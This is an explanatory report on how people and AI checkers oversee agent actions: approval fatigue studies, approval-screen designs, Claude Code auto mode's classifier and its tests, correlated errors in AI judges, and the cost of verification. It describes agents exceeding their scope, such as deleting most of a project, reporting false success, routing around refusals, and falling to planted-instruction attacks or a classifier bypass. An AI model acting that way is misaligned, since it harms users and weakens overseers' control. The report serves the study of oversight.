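Human factors researchers described habituation and automation bias long before AI agents existed. *Habituation* is a weakening response to a signal that appears often but rarely matters. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions without looking for evidence that they are wrong. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment in which people accepted consent dialogs that resembled familiar ones without considering them, and a 2012 study in which few Android users paid attention to the permission screens for new apps or understood them.

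The two tendencies need different remedies. Fewer prompts should reduce habituation, but they won't help a staff member who reads every request and trusts the agent's statement that the parcel is lost, because she needs evidence from another source.

Developers call it *approval fatigue* when users face so many approval prompts that they start approving them without scrutiny. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the search company Perplexity both named it as a core vulnerability in responses to a US government consultation. Google DeepMind's researchers expect attackers to exploit it by wearing reviewers down or by giving harmful requests harmless-looking summaries.

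### Anthropic's approval rates and experiment

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

An attentive user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. But many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

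To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

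With this many testers, chance alone would probably shift the overall figure by only about two percentage points. A bigger limitation is that each tester was shown only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether the same person becomes less careful as a session goes on. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who worked fast and clicked readily from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group.

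The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. A developer might read a command more carefully if it would run on her own laptop, but people may also be more careful than usual when they know someone is evaluating them. The 13.6% figure could therefore be too low or too high for ordinary work.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures when it announced that an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands, would replace most prompts. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was. Even so, the 13.6% figure is worrying unless it is off by a large margin.

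About 83% of the testers who saw the command early also approved it, so fatigue within a session can explain only a small part of this result, even if it caused the whole drop from 17% to 5%. The testers may have had a habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work, or may not have cared about files that weren't theirs.

### What changes when the prompt shows more

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people decide better when the approval screen shows them more information. They assigned 20 volunteers to each of four approval screens. The 80 participants each judged 12 requests from an agent, making 960 decisions in all. Six of the 12 requests broke a restriction the user had set.

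The simplest screen showed a short description of the action. Another added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. A further version added the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps in time order. The researchers' design, the *Cumulative Consent Ledger*, had the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence of the action. In the invoice case, it showed the user's restriction verbatim and a statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor, with links to the steps that supported this. Participants had to decide for themselves whether the action broke the restriction.

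| What the participant saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Unsafe approvals were 30.8 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the plainest screen. The full log accounted for 22.5 points of that drop, so most of it came from giving people more information. Participants became slightly more reluctant to approve anything, but legitimate approvals fell by only about six points.

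The ledger's advantage over the log is less certain. Participants approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the researchers estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The interval is wide because each screen had only 20 users, and a participant who is careless in one decision tends to be careless in all 12. The ledger could therefore help a lot or make no difference. Where a violation depended on several linked steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

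The ledger also introduces a new risk, because its summary can be wrong. In a separate test, the program that would supply the summaries detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. A reviewer who trusts a clear but mistaken summary would be showing automation bias towards the ledger itself. Hossain and colleagues suggest testing for this bias by showing people false summaries.

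Better prompts also take longer to read. At the median times in the table, a hundred decisions would take about 55 minutes with the ledger and 27 with the short description. The shop could spare the extra time for a few unusual refunds a day, but probably not for every refund.

### Rules that users write beforehand

One way to reduce prompts is to let users settle some questions in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in a preregistered study, with the main hypotheses and analyses recorded before the data came in. The 113 people in the final sample, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a lounge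 pass.

One group approved or refused every action as it came up. Another saw only the actions that a model had escalated. A third group wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

People who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the overreach, compared with about 60% for those who judged every action and 54% for those with the automated reviewer. After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who judged every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than those with the automated reviewer, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

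The rules protected people poorly because participants set 114 of 140 to "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when prompted, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, which none of the assigned tasks required, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They couldn't have known beforehand that "never" wouldn't interfere with their tasks.

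The rule writers saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that judged everything. Part of this gap may exist because "never" rules had already blocked some actions that people would have refused. But the rule writers' overall block rate of 40% includes those automatic refusals, so they can't explain why this group blocked less overall. Perhaps people who had written a rule felt they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's data aren't enough to tell.

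Approving overreach was also not always a mistake. Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight. All 31 rule writers who were asked about that call approved it. Other approvals are harder to defend. In 56 cases, a rule writer had said before the simulation that the agent should never take a particular action, but had then chosen "ask" for that action's category. When prompted, the rule writers approved 24 of these actions.

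The simulation put no real money or data at risk. Yan also recruited some rule writers later, to even out the groups. Among the 94 people originally assigned at random, the gap between writing rules and judging every action was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, though only 16 of them wrote rules.

These results aren't evidence against rules that allow or refuse an action without asking anyone, such as the shop's gate refusing a 420-euro refund on a 240-euro order. But how well an "ask" rule works depends on the prompt it produces and the person who answers it.

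### What happens in ordinary work

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt had given too little information to judge the action (some reports involved both). One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

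The 105 reports can't show how often approval fails, because people seldom post about a prompt that worked. They do show that approval was rarely the only weak point. Model errors were a factor in 168 reports, and the limits of the agent software's guardrails were a factor in 218. Zhong and colleagues propose holding an agent's file changes in a separate layer until the user has seen their combined effect, and interrupting the work only for sensitive access, such as reading a password file. The user would then review the combined result once instead of approving many separate commands. This suits files better than payments, which the shop can't undo after an end-of-day review.

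Developers' own accounts help explain how permission prompts become less effective. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

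About three quarters of respondents also said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Respondents probably overstated how careful they were, but their answers suggest that people check more carefully when a request looks risky. That approach fails when a dangerous request looks routine.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. Some software learns from past decisions what to permit in future. If the shop's staff had clicked through 200 unusual refunds during a busy December because they were exhausted, the software could learn to keep permitting such refunds.

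A refusal can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach stayed within the limit he had meant to set. A staff member who refuses a payment to the sister may object only to paying that account, or to any refund on the order, and the software should let her say which.

Knowing about the dangers doesn't seem to make people more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both their awareness of incidents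 and their approvals. Developers who reviewed code carefully were not reliably more careful with actions. But those who inspected a line-by-line comparison of changed files were less likely to approve four of the most sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. The survey can't establish cause, though this last pattern fits Hossain and colleagues' finding that people decide better with something concrete to inspect.

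### Is approval failing, or do developers use it badly?

Each of the three experiments measured how many people refused bad requests planted by the researchers. This evidence could mean that human approval is failing as a safeguard and should no longer count as one, or that it fails because agents ask people too often and show them too little.

| Experiment | Bad requests | Refused |
|---|---|---|
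| Anthropic, coding prompts | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Half | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ledger | Half | 75.8% |
| Yan, every action judged | 7 of 18 | about 60% |

The bad requests ranged from dangerous commands to travel insurance, so the table can't show why refusal rates differed. But people refused far more of them in the two experiments where judging requests was their main job and bad ones were common. Anthropic's testers were busy with coding and had one bad request to find. Real approvals are more like that, and wrong refunds may be even rarer. The shop therefore shouldn't expect the better results, which came under favourable conditions, from a clerk who sees one wrong request a month.

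There is stronger evidence that approval prompts show too little than that they appear too often. Hossain and colleagues found that changing what people saw made a large difference. The evidence against frequent prompts comes from Anthropic's comparison of different testers, developers' accounts of their own habits, and modelling. In Yan's study, fewer prompts didn't lead people to refuse more, although 18 actions may be too few to tire anyone.

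The modelling is still useful for deciding what to send a reviewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system which sends a reviewer five actions a day can be safer than one which sends five hundred, because each request uses up some of her attention. Anthropic's rates illustrate this, if we assume that the decline is real. Suppose an agent proposes 500 actions, five of them dangerous, and the reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous actions among the first 50 she sees and 5% after that. If she sees all 500, she will catch about 0.3 of the five on average. If a filter shows her only 20 actions, including four of the dangerous ones, she will catch about 0.7.

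However, the filter has to be good at passing dangerous actions to the reviewer. If only one of the five reached her, she would catch 0.17 dangerous actions on average, fewer than if she had seen everything. Even with the better filter, more than four of the five would go ahead unless something else stopped them. Asking less often isn't enough if people approve most of what they do see. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft recommends escalating only high-impact or uncertain actions. That seems sensible, but the reviewer would also need better information about each one.

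Wang and colleagues defend human approval by arguing that only the user knows what she wants. They also treat the wide use of approval in products as evidence that it works better than fully automated judgement. This argument is weaker, because companies may adopt approval prompts that are cheap to build or that shift responsibility to the user. Anthropic changed its default four months later, which shows how quickly a count of products that use approval can become outdated.

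On balance, the usual prompt asking a person to approve a single command offers little protection. People are still needed for questions that depend on what someone intended. They answer those questions better when software has gathered the evidence and fixed rules have already handled the requests that need no judgement.

### Plans and single commands

Users of the same product rejected 39% of plans but refused only 3% of shell commands. This gap is the best sign from ordinary use that people haven't stopped paying attention, since they object often when they can assess what they are asked to approve. A plan describes the work in terms of the users' goal and usually arrives before they have turned to something else. A shell command arrives in the middle of the work, and its text may not show its effect.

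But a user may reject a plan for reasons other than danger, such as preferring another design or having forgotten to mention a requirement. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands. Anthropic reports no test in which it planted a harmful step in a plan, so nobody can yet compare how well people catch danger in plans and commands.

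The contrast supports asking people about the direction of the work while they can still change it easily. Approving a plan doesn't authorise every step, so if a staff member has agreed to refund the lost parcel and the account turns out to be the sister's, the agent needs to ask them again.

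## Using one AI system to check another

If people approve nearly every command an agent shows them, a second model could do the checking instead. An *AI checker* is a model that judges another model's claims or proposed actions. It doesn't get bored, and a review often costs only a few cents. But the checker may make the same mistakes as the agent, so its verdict is useful only to someone who knows how often the checker is wrong.

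### Judging a payment and judging a report

The refund shop could use a checker both before and after a payment. Before it, the checker could judge whether sending 240 euros to the sister's account fits what the customer asked for and what the shop allows. Most of the evidence for that is in the conversation and the proposal. After the payment, the checker could judge whether "refund issued" is true, but the evidence for that is in the payment provider's ledger. A checker that reads only the agent's transcript can't tell a successful refund from a transfer that failed after the provider accepted the request.

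Advani tested how well models judge such reports, using customer-service runs from tau2-bench. Five models, all from 2025 or earlier, read up to 295 transcripts and estimated whether the agent had completed its task. Advani scored them by AUROC, here the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65, even when the prompt included the full task specification, which the agents had not seen.

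The judges tended to treat confident language as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated runs with phrases such as "successfully updated" 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs in which the agent reported failure. They still did so when Advani compared only failed runs, which an accurate judge would have rated incomplete.

Wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because deleting the closing message raised the best judge's score only from 0.58 to 0.64. The judges also had some relevant evidence in the results of the tool calls, but made poor use of it.

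A much simpler program, which learned from labelled examples which words and word pairs tend to accompany false success, did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Advani also reports that when each method could flag 10% of runs, this program found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%, but that comparison is unfair to the judge. The published precision figures imply that nearly half the runs in the judge's test were false successes, so the judge could have found at most 22% of them by flagging a tenth of the runs. In the program's test, only about 7% of runs were false successes. The AUROC scores are a better comparison, and they still favour the program.

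However, the program recognises wording and does not check facts. Its score fell below 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Advani recommends using it to choose which runs to examine, and checking the system's state directly when more is at stake. For a refund, checking the ledger is cheaper and more reliable than asking a model.

### How auto mode decides on a tool call

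Claude Code's auto mode uses a checker to judge actions before they run. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes how it handles each tool call:

1. Fixed rules come first. Reading and searching files go ahead, as do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let almost any command run.
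2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which in March was the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It first answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If that answer is to block, the same model considers the action again and reasons before it decides.
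5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the refusal with the reason and can look for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations from its input, so the agent can't argue that a deletion is safe because the user "implicitly approved it earlier". It also removes tool results, because an attacker would plant instructions there. A separate program scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

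Without this material, if the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's name in a query or made it up. But Anthropic found that the classifier caught fewer overreaching actions when it was given everything. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. By August, Anthropic had restored some context in a safer form. Claude Code now indicates to the classifier whether a code repository is public and whether a command could discard unsaved work.

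A user's request can authorise many risky actions if it is specific enough, but "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, are hard refusals, which the classifier should never approve even if the user asks. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. A hard refusal is weaker than a rule in a deterministic gate because a language model still decides whether an action belongs in that category.

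### Who tested auto mode, and what they found

Most published results come from Anthropic or firms working with it. The main exception is *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reports a test using tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not.

| Test | Who ran it | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls from the vendor's staff | Vendor | not measured | 0.4% |
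| 52 real overreaching actions | Vendor | 17% | not measured |
| 1,000 constructed attempts to leak data | Vendor | 5.7% | not measured |
| Attacks inserted into coding sessions | Outside firm working with the vendor | 12%, then 7% after changes | not reported |
| 253 actions on ambiguous tasks | Independent academics | 81% | 31.9% of those the classifier judged |

The 17% is based on about nine misses, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It also reflects a choice to accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. The quick first answer alone missed only 6.6% of these actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary tool calls, which the second look cut to 0.4%. In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the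 PR" as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

Ji and colleagues tested the same weakness on much harder tasks. More than a third of the actions in their test were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. Among the 160 actions it did judge, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure to the harder tasks and don't consider the results contradictory. Their test dates from April, before Anthropic's later changes. Still, a shop whose staff give vague instructions should expect a miss rate above 17%.

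The outside firm in the table is Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety. It showed Anthropic some successful attacks, waited for Anthropic to improve the classifier, and tested it again with attacks Anthropic had not seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. This is good evidence that the fixes also worked against attacks Apollo had not shared.

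Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 planted-instruction attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the classifier, because even with permission checks turned off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models. The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative about automated review in general, because attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Codex's automatic reviewer.

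Anthropic had a model grade real-use sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It counted serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. This appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but the two groups of sessions may have involved different work. Because the figures are shares of flagged sessions, the auto-mode rate would also be lower if the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions more readily for minor problems, even if auto mode prevented no harm.

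An outside researcher also reported in August that he had bypassed auto mode. According to the blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic replied that the classifier is a best-effort measure and that the real boundary is isolating the agent and restricting its network access.

### AI reviewers of code

Code review is a demanding test of AI checkers because the reviewer can gather evidence by running the code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 agent-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All the changes had passed a benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. The reviewers saw the original problem report and could write and run their own tests, but could not see the official fix.

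Opus, the largest of the three models, accepted 45% of the wrong changes at high effort, the best result of any model and setting, and 67% at low effort. Higher effort makes a model do more work before it answers. Opus rejected only 6% of the correct changes at any setting. If one change in six is wrong, as in the benchmark data, using Opus at medium effort would raise the share of correct changes among those accepted from 83% to 91%. That is worth having for about nine cents a review, but many wrong changes would still be accepted.

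These reviewers may be better than the figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the problem report may not have required what the stricter test checked, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. Two of the three authors belong to Trust My Bot, a project that has an AI review every code change first, so they had no obvious reason to make such reviewers look bad.

The evidence from ordinary projects is harder to interpret. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests on GitHub. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 that only review agents had commented on and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. In 60.2% of the 98 agent-reviewed requests that projects closed without merging, fewer than about a third of the comments raised a substantial problem such as a crash or a security flaw.

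They conclude that noisy comments contribute to abandonment, but they can't show this from their data because they didn't measure noise in the requests that projects merged. People may also comment mainly on changes they already want, which would explain much of the gap in merge rates. A lower merge rate isn't necessarily a fault in a reviewer, since a good reviewer stops bad changes. The finding about noise is still useful, because developers who see mostly trivial comments will probably start ignoring them.

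### When checkers make the same mistakes

If one checker misses 10% of false reports, adding another seems an easy improvement. Two checkers that each miss 10% will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they always miss the same reports. In general, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the miss rate of each checker and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones.

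Measured correlations between models' errors are high. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if errors were independent. At that correlation, two checkers that each miss 10% of errors would both miss about 6%. These figures are only a rough guide to checking refunds, which is a different task from choosing between answers.

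Choosing a second checker from another company may not help much. In the same study, errors correlated about as strongly between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). Smaller open models shared few errors with the leading ones but made many more of their own. A panel of all 11 models reached 91.5% accuracy by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

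Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or leaves open another. A panel of n judges with an average correlation of ρ is worth roughly n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. The average correlation among these nine was 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

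Questions with firmer answers show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. When models judged other models, they overrated weaker ones, especially those from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the right answer, but the vote couldn't show which one.

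The checker is often the same product as the agent. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 2.83 million agent-written pull requests, of which 8.8% received a review from an identifiable AI tool. In 84% of those cases, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it. One product can run several models, so this doesn't always mean that a model reviewed its own work. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reports that UK business leaders also use one AI to fact-check another.

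### Is the verdict just another claim?

Critics argue that an AI checker adds one more unverified claim. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI code reviewer with no outside specification can only compare the code with itself, and that a reviewer from the same model family is likely to miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code. Similarly, if the shop's checker reads only the refund agent's transcript and answers "confirmed", the refund still hasn't been checked against the ledger.

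Defenders of AI checkers reply that the realistic alternative is often a person who isn't paying attention. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the classifier stopped 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed. The classifier's block rate also stayed steady in long sessions.

AI reviewers sometimes examine material that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the Nature journals. One scientist said an AI reviewer had found a possible error in a paper's core data in raw code that a human reviewer would not have opened. But another scientist used Claude Code to check an AI reviewer's point, so some of the apparent confirmation came from a second AI system.

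The critics are right about "refund issued", because a fluent verdict can't replace checking the ledger. The defenders have the better case for routine shell commands, where the classifier has most of the evidence it needs and people do badly. But the classifier's performance has to be measured on work similar to what it will check, since the same classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions in one test and 70% of the dangerous actions it judged in another.

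A checker's verdict is more reliable if it has evidence separate from the agent's account. The shop's code can fetch the ledger entry and compare its fields without a model. A model becomes useful when the evidence is text, such as a carrier's letter that may or may not confirm the loss. The code should fetch that letter from the carrier's system so that the checker doesn't depend on the agent's summary.

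The shop also needs to know the checker's error rates to interpret a pass. Of the shop's 970 reports of "refund issued", 20 were false. Suppose a checker misses 10% of false reports and wrongly flags 6% of true ones. It would flag about 75 reports, 18 of them false, and pass 895, two of them false. The share of false reports would fall from about 2% of all reports to about 0.2% of those passed. A checker that misses 45% of false reports, like the best code reviewer, would pass nine of them, or about 1% of the reports it passed.

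To measure those rates, people have to audit samples that include passed reports, because the false reports that the checker missed are not among the flagged ones. With two false reports among 895, a random sample of 100 would contain neither about four times in five. The shop could learn more by giving the checker 100 old reports known to be false and counting how many pass. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find the errors that judges share. The set should include cases that fooled the refund agent, since the checker may well fail on those too.

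## Why checking falls behind production

An organisation that automates its checks still depends on people's time, because people have to audit samples of the AI checker's verdicts. It can run twice as many agents next month by paying for more computing, but it can't find twice as many experienced staff that quickly. The *verification gap* is the difference between how much output an organisation produces and how much of it anyone checks. The gap can widen when production grows faster than checking, even if people check more than before.

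### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the problem as a race between two costs. In slightly simplified notation, the cost of automating a task i is

c_A(i) = H(i) / (K × (A + P))

H(i) is how complex the task is to measure, meaning how many hard-to-observe things a correct answer depends on. K is computing power, A is public knowledge, and P is a firm's private knowledge, such as its records of past cases. Doubling computing power halves the cost of every task.

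The cost of verifying the result is

c_H(i) = w(S) × t(i) / S

Here t(i) is the time until an outcome becomes known, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. S is the checker's experience, which shortens that time because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out. The checker's hourly wage, w, also rises with experience. Suppose a novice on 20 euros an hour needs an hour for a check, and someone with three times the experience needs 20 minutes. The expert's check costs 15 euros if she earns 45 euros an hour, but if she earns 75, it costs 25 euros, which is more than the novice's 20.

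As computing power grows, agents get cheaper but the cost of checking stays the same, because computing power appears only in the first equation.

A firm automates a task when c_A is below the wage it would otherwise pay, and it can afford to check the result when c_H is below B, the most it will spend on checking. These two conditions give four zones, shown here with examples from the refund shop.

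| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe Industrial Zone": sending a refund | "Runaway Risk Zone": advising which carrier will lose fewest parcels over five years |
| **Expensive to automate** | "Human Artisan Zone": repacking a damaged vase | "Pure Tacit Zone": choosing the next head of the shop |

The model's measure of risk is the *measurability gap*, the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. This measure can understate the risk. If agents can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can afford to check 50%, the gap is 10 points. But if only 30% of tasks are in both groups, agents could be doing another 30% that nobody can afford to check.

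A firm can keep paying people to do a task in the risk zone, pay more for checking than it thinks checking is worth, or run the agent unchecked. The last option is the most tempting when somebody else bears the cost of the errors. Suppose checking each of the shop's 970 "refund issued" reports by hand costs three euros, or 2,910 euros in all. Of the 20 customers whose refunds never went out, ten complain, and each complaint costs the shop 100 euros in staff time and goodwill. The other ten never notice and lose 240 euros each. Skipping the checks saves the shop 1,910 euros and costs those ten customers 2,400. Catalini and colleagues call such harm the "Trojan Horse" externality, and they expect competition to push firms towards it.

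### Can checking become cheaper?

These equations are assumptions rather than estimates from data, and some are too strong. The model treats unverified agent work as contributing nothing to output, yet 950 of the shop's 970 reports are true whether or not anyone checks them. It also treats each kind of task as either affordable to check or not, which leaves out the option of checking only a sample.

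The model's weakest assumption is that checking stays tied to human time. This is partly true by definition, because any check that a program can run, such as a software test, counts as execution in the model, and only checks that nobody has yet automated count as verification. The model therefore can't show that checking in the ordinary sense has to keep taking human time.

In several cases, checking now takes far less work. The shop's code can look up all 970 refunds in the payment ledger at almost no cost, so skipping the check no longer saves money. For the Riemann hypothesis, Lean's kernel checked the proof, so reviewers did not have to read its 17 million lines.

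Other checks remain hard to automate or speed up. There is no record to consult on whether a new refund policy was a good idea, and a faster computer doesn't make next year's sales figures arrive sooner. The formula probably exaggerates the cost of checking even here, since it multiplies the whole wait by a wage, and managers aren't paid just to wait. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that the checker remains liable for the whole period.

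They also recommend investing in better monitoring tools and training, so they don't think the cost of checking is fixed. A more defensible claim is that agents get cheaper without any effort from the firms that use them, while checking gets cheaper only if someone develops better ways to do it. Such methods have been much easier to develop for claims about records and formal statements than for judgements about whether a piece of work was the right thing to do.

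### Fifty reviews a day

Until checking takes less effort, work waits in a queue. Suppose the shop's reviewers can decide 50 escalated refunds a day. The simplest queueing model treats the reviewers as a single desk, with requests arriving at random and reviews varying randomly in length. If λ requests arrive each day and the desk can handle μ, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(μ − λ) days, provided λ is smaller than μ.

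| Requests a day | Capacity used | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 0.04 days |
| 40 | 80% | 0.1 days |
| 48 | 96% | 0.5 days |
| 49 | 98% | 1 day |
| 80 | 160% | no stable average, since the backlog keeps growing |

A 20% increase, from 40 requests to 48, makes the average wait five times as long. Reviewers with little slack can't catch up after a busy morning. A manager who sees reviewers cope well with 40 requests may therefore be surprised by how much longer the waits are at 48.

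At 80 requests a day, the backlog grows by 30 a day. After 20 working days it contains 600 refunds, or 12 days of work for the reviewers. To avoid a backlog, the shop can have its reviewers check at most 50 of every 80 requests (62.5%), and the other 30 must go through unreviewed or not at all.

The reviewers could also skim. If they halved the time they spend on each request, they could handle 100 a day and the average wait would fall to 0.05 days. That would be shorter than the wait before the agents arrived, even though the checks would be less thorough, so waiting time alone can't show whether checking has kept up.

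### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Most of its estimates use the 564 developers who were active for at least three months.

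Output did double, from 21.2 pull requests a month for the average active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. It is less certain how much of the increase AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. Two stricter methods gave average increases of only 14% to 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

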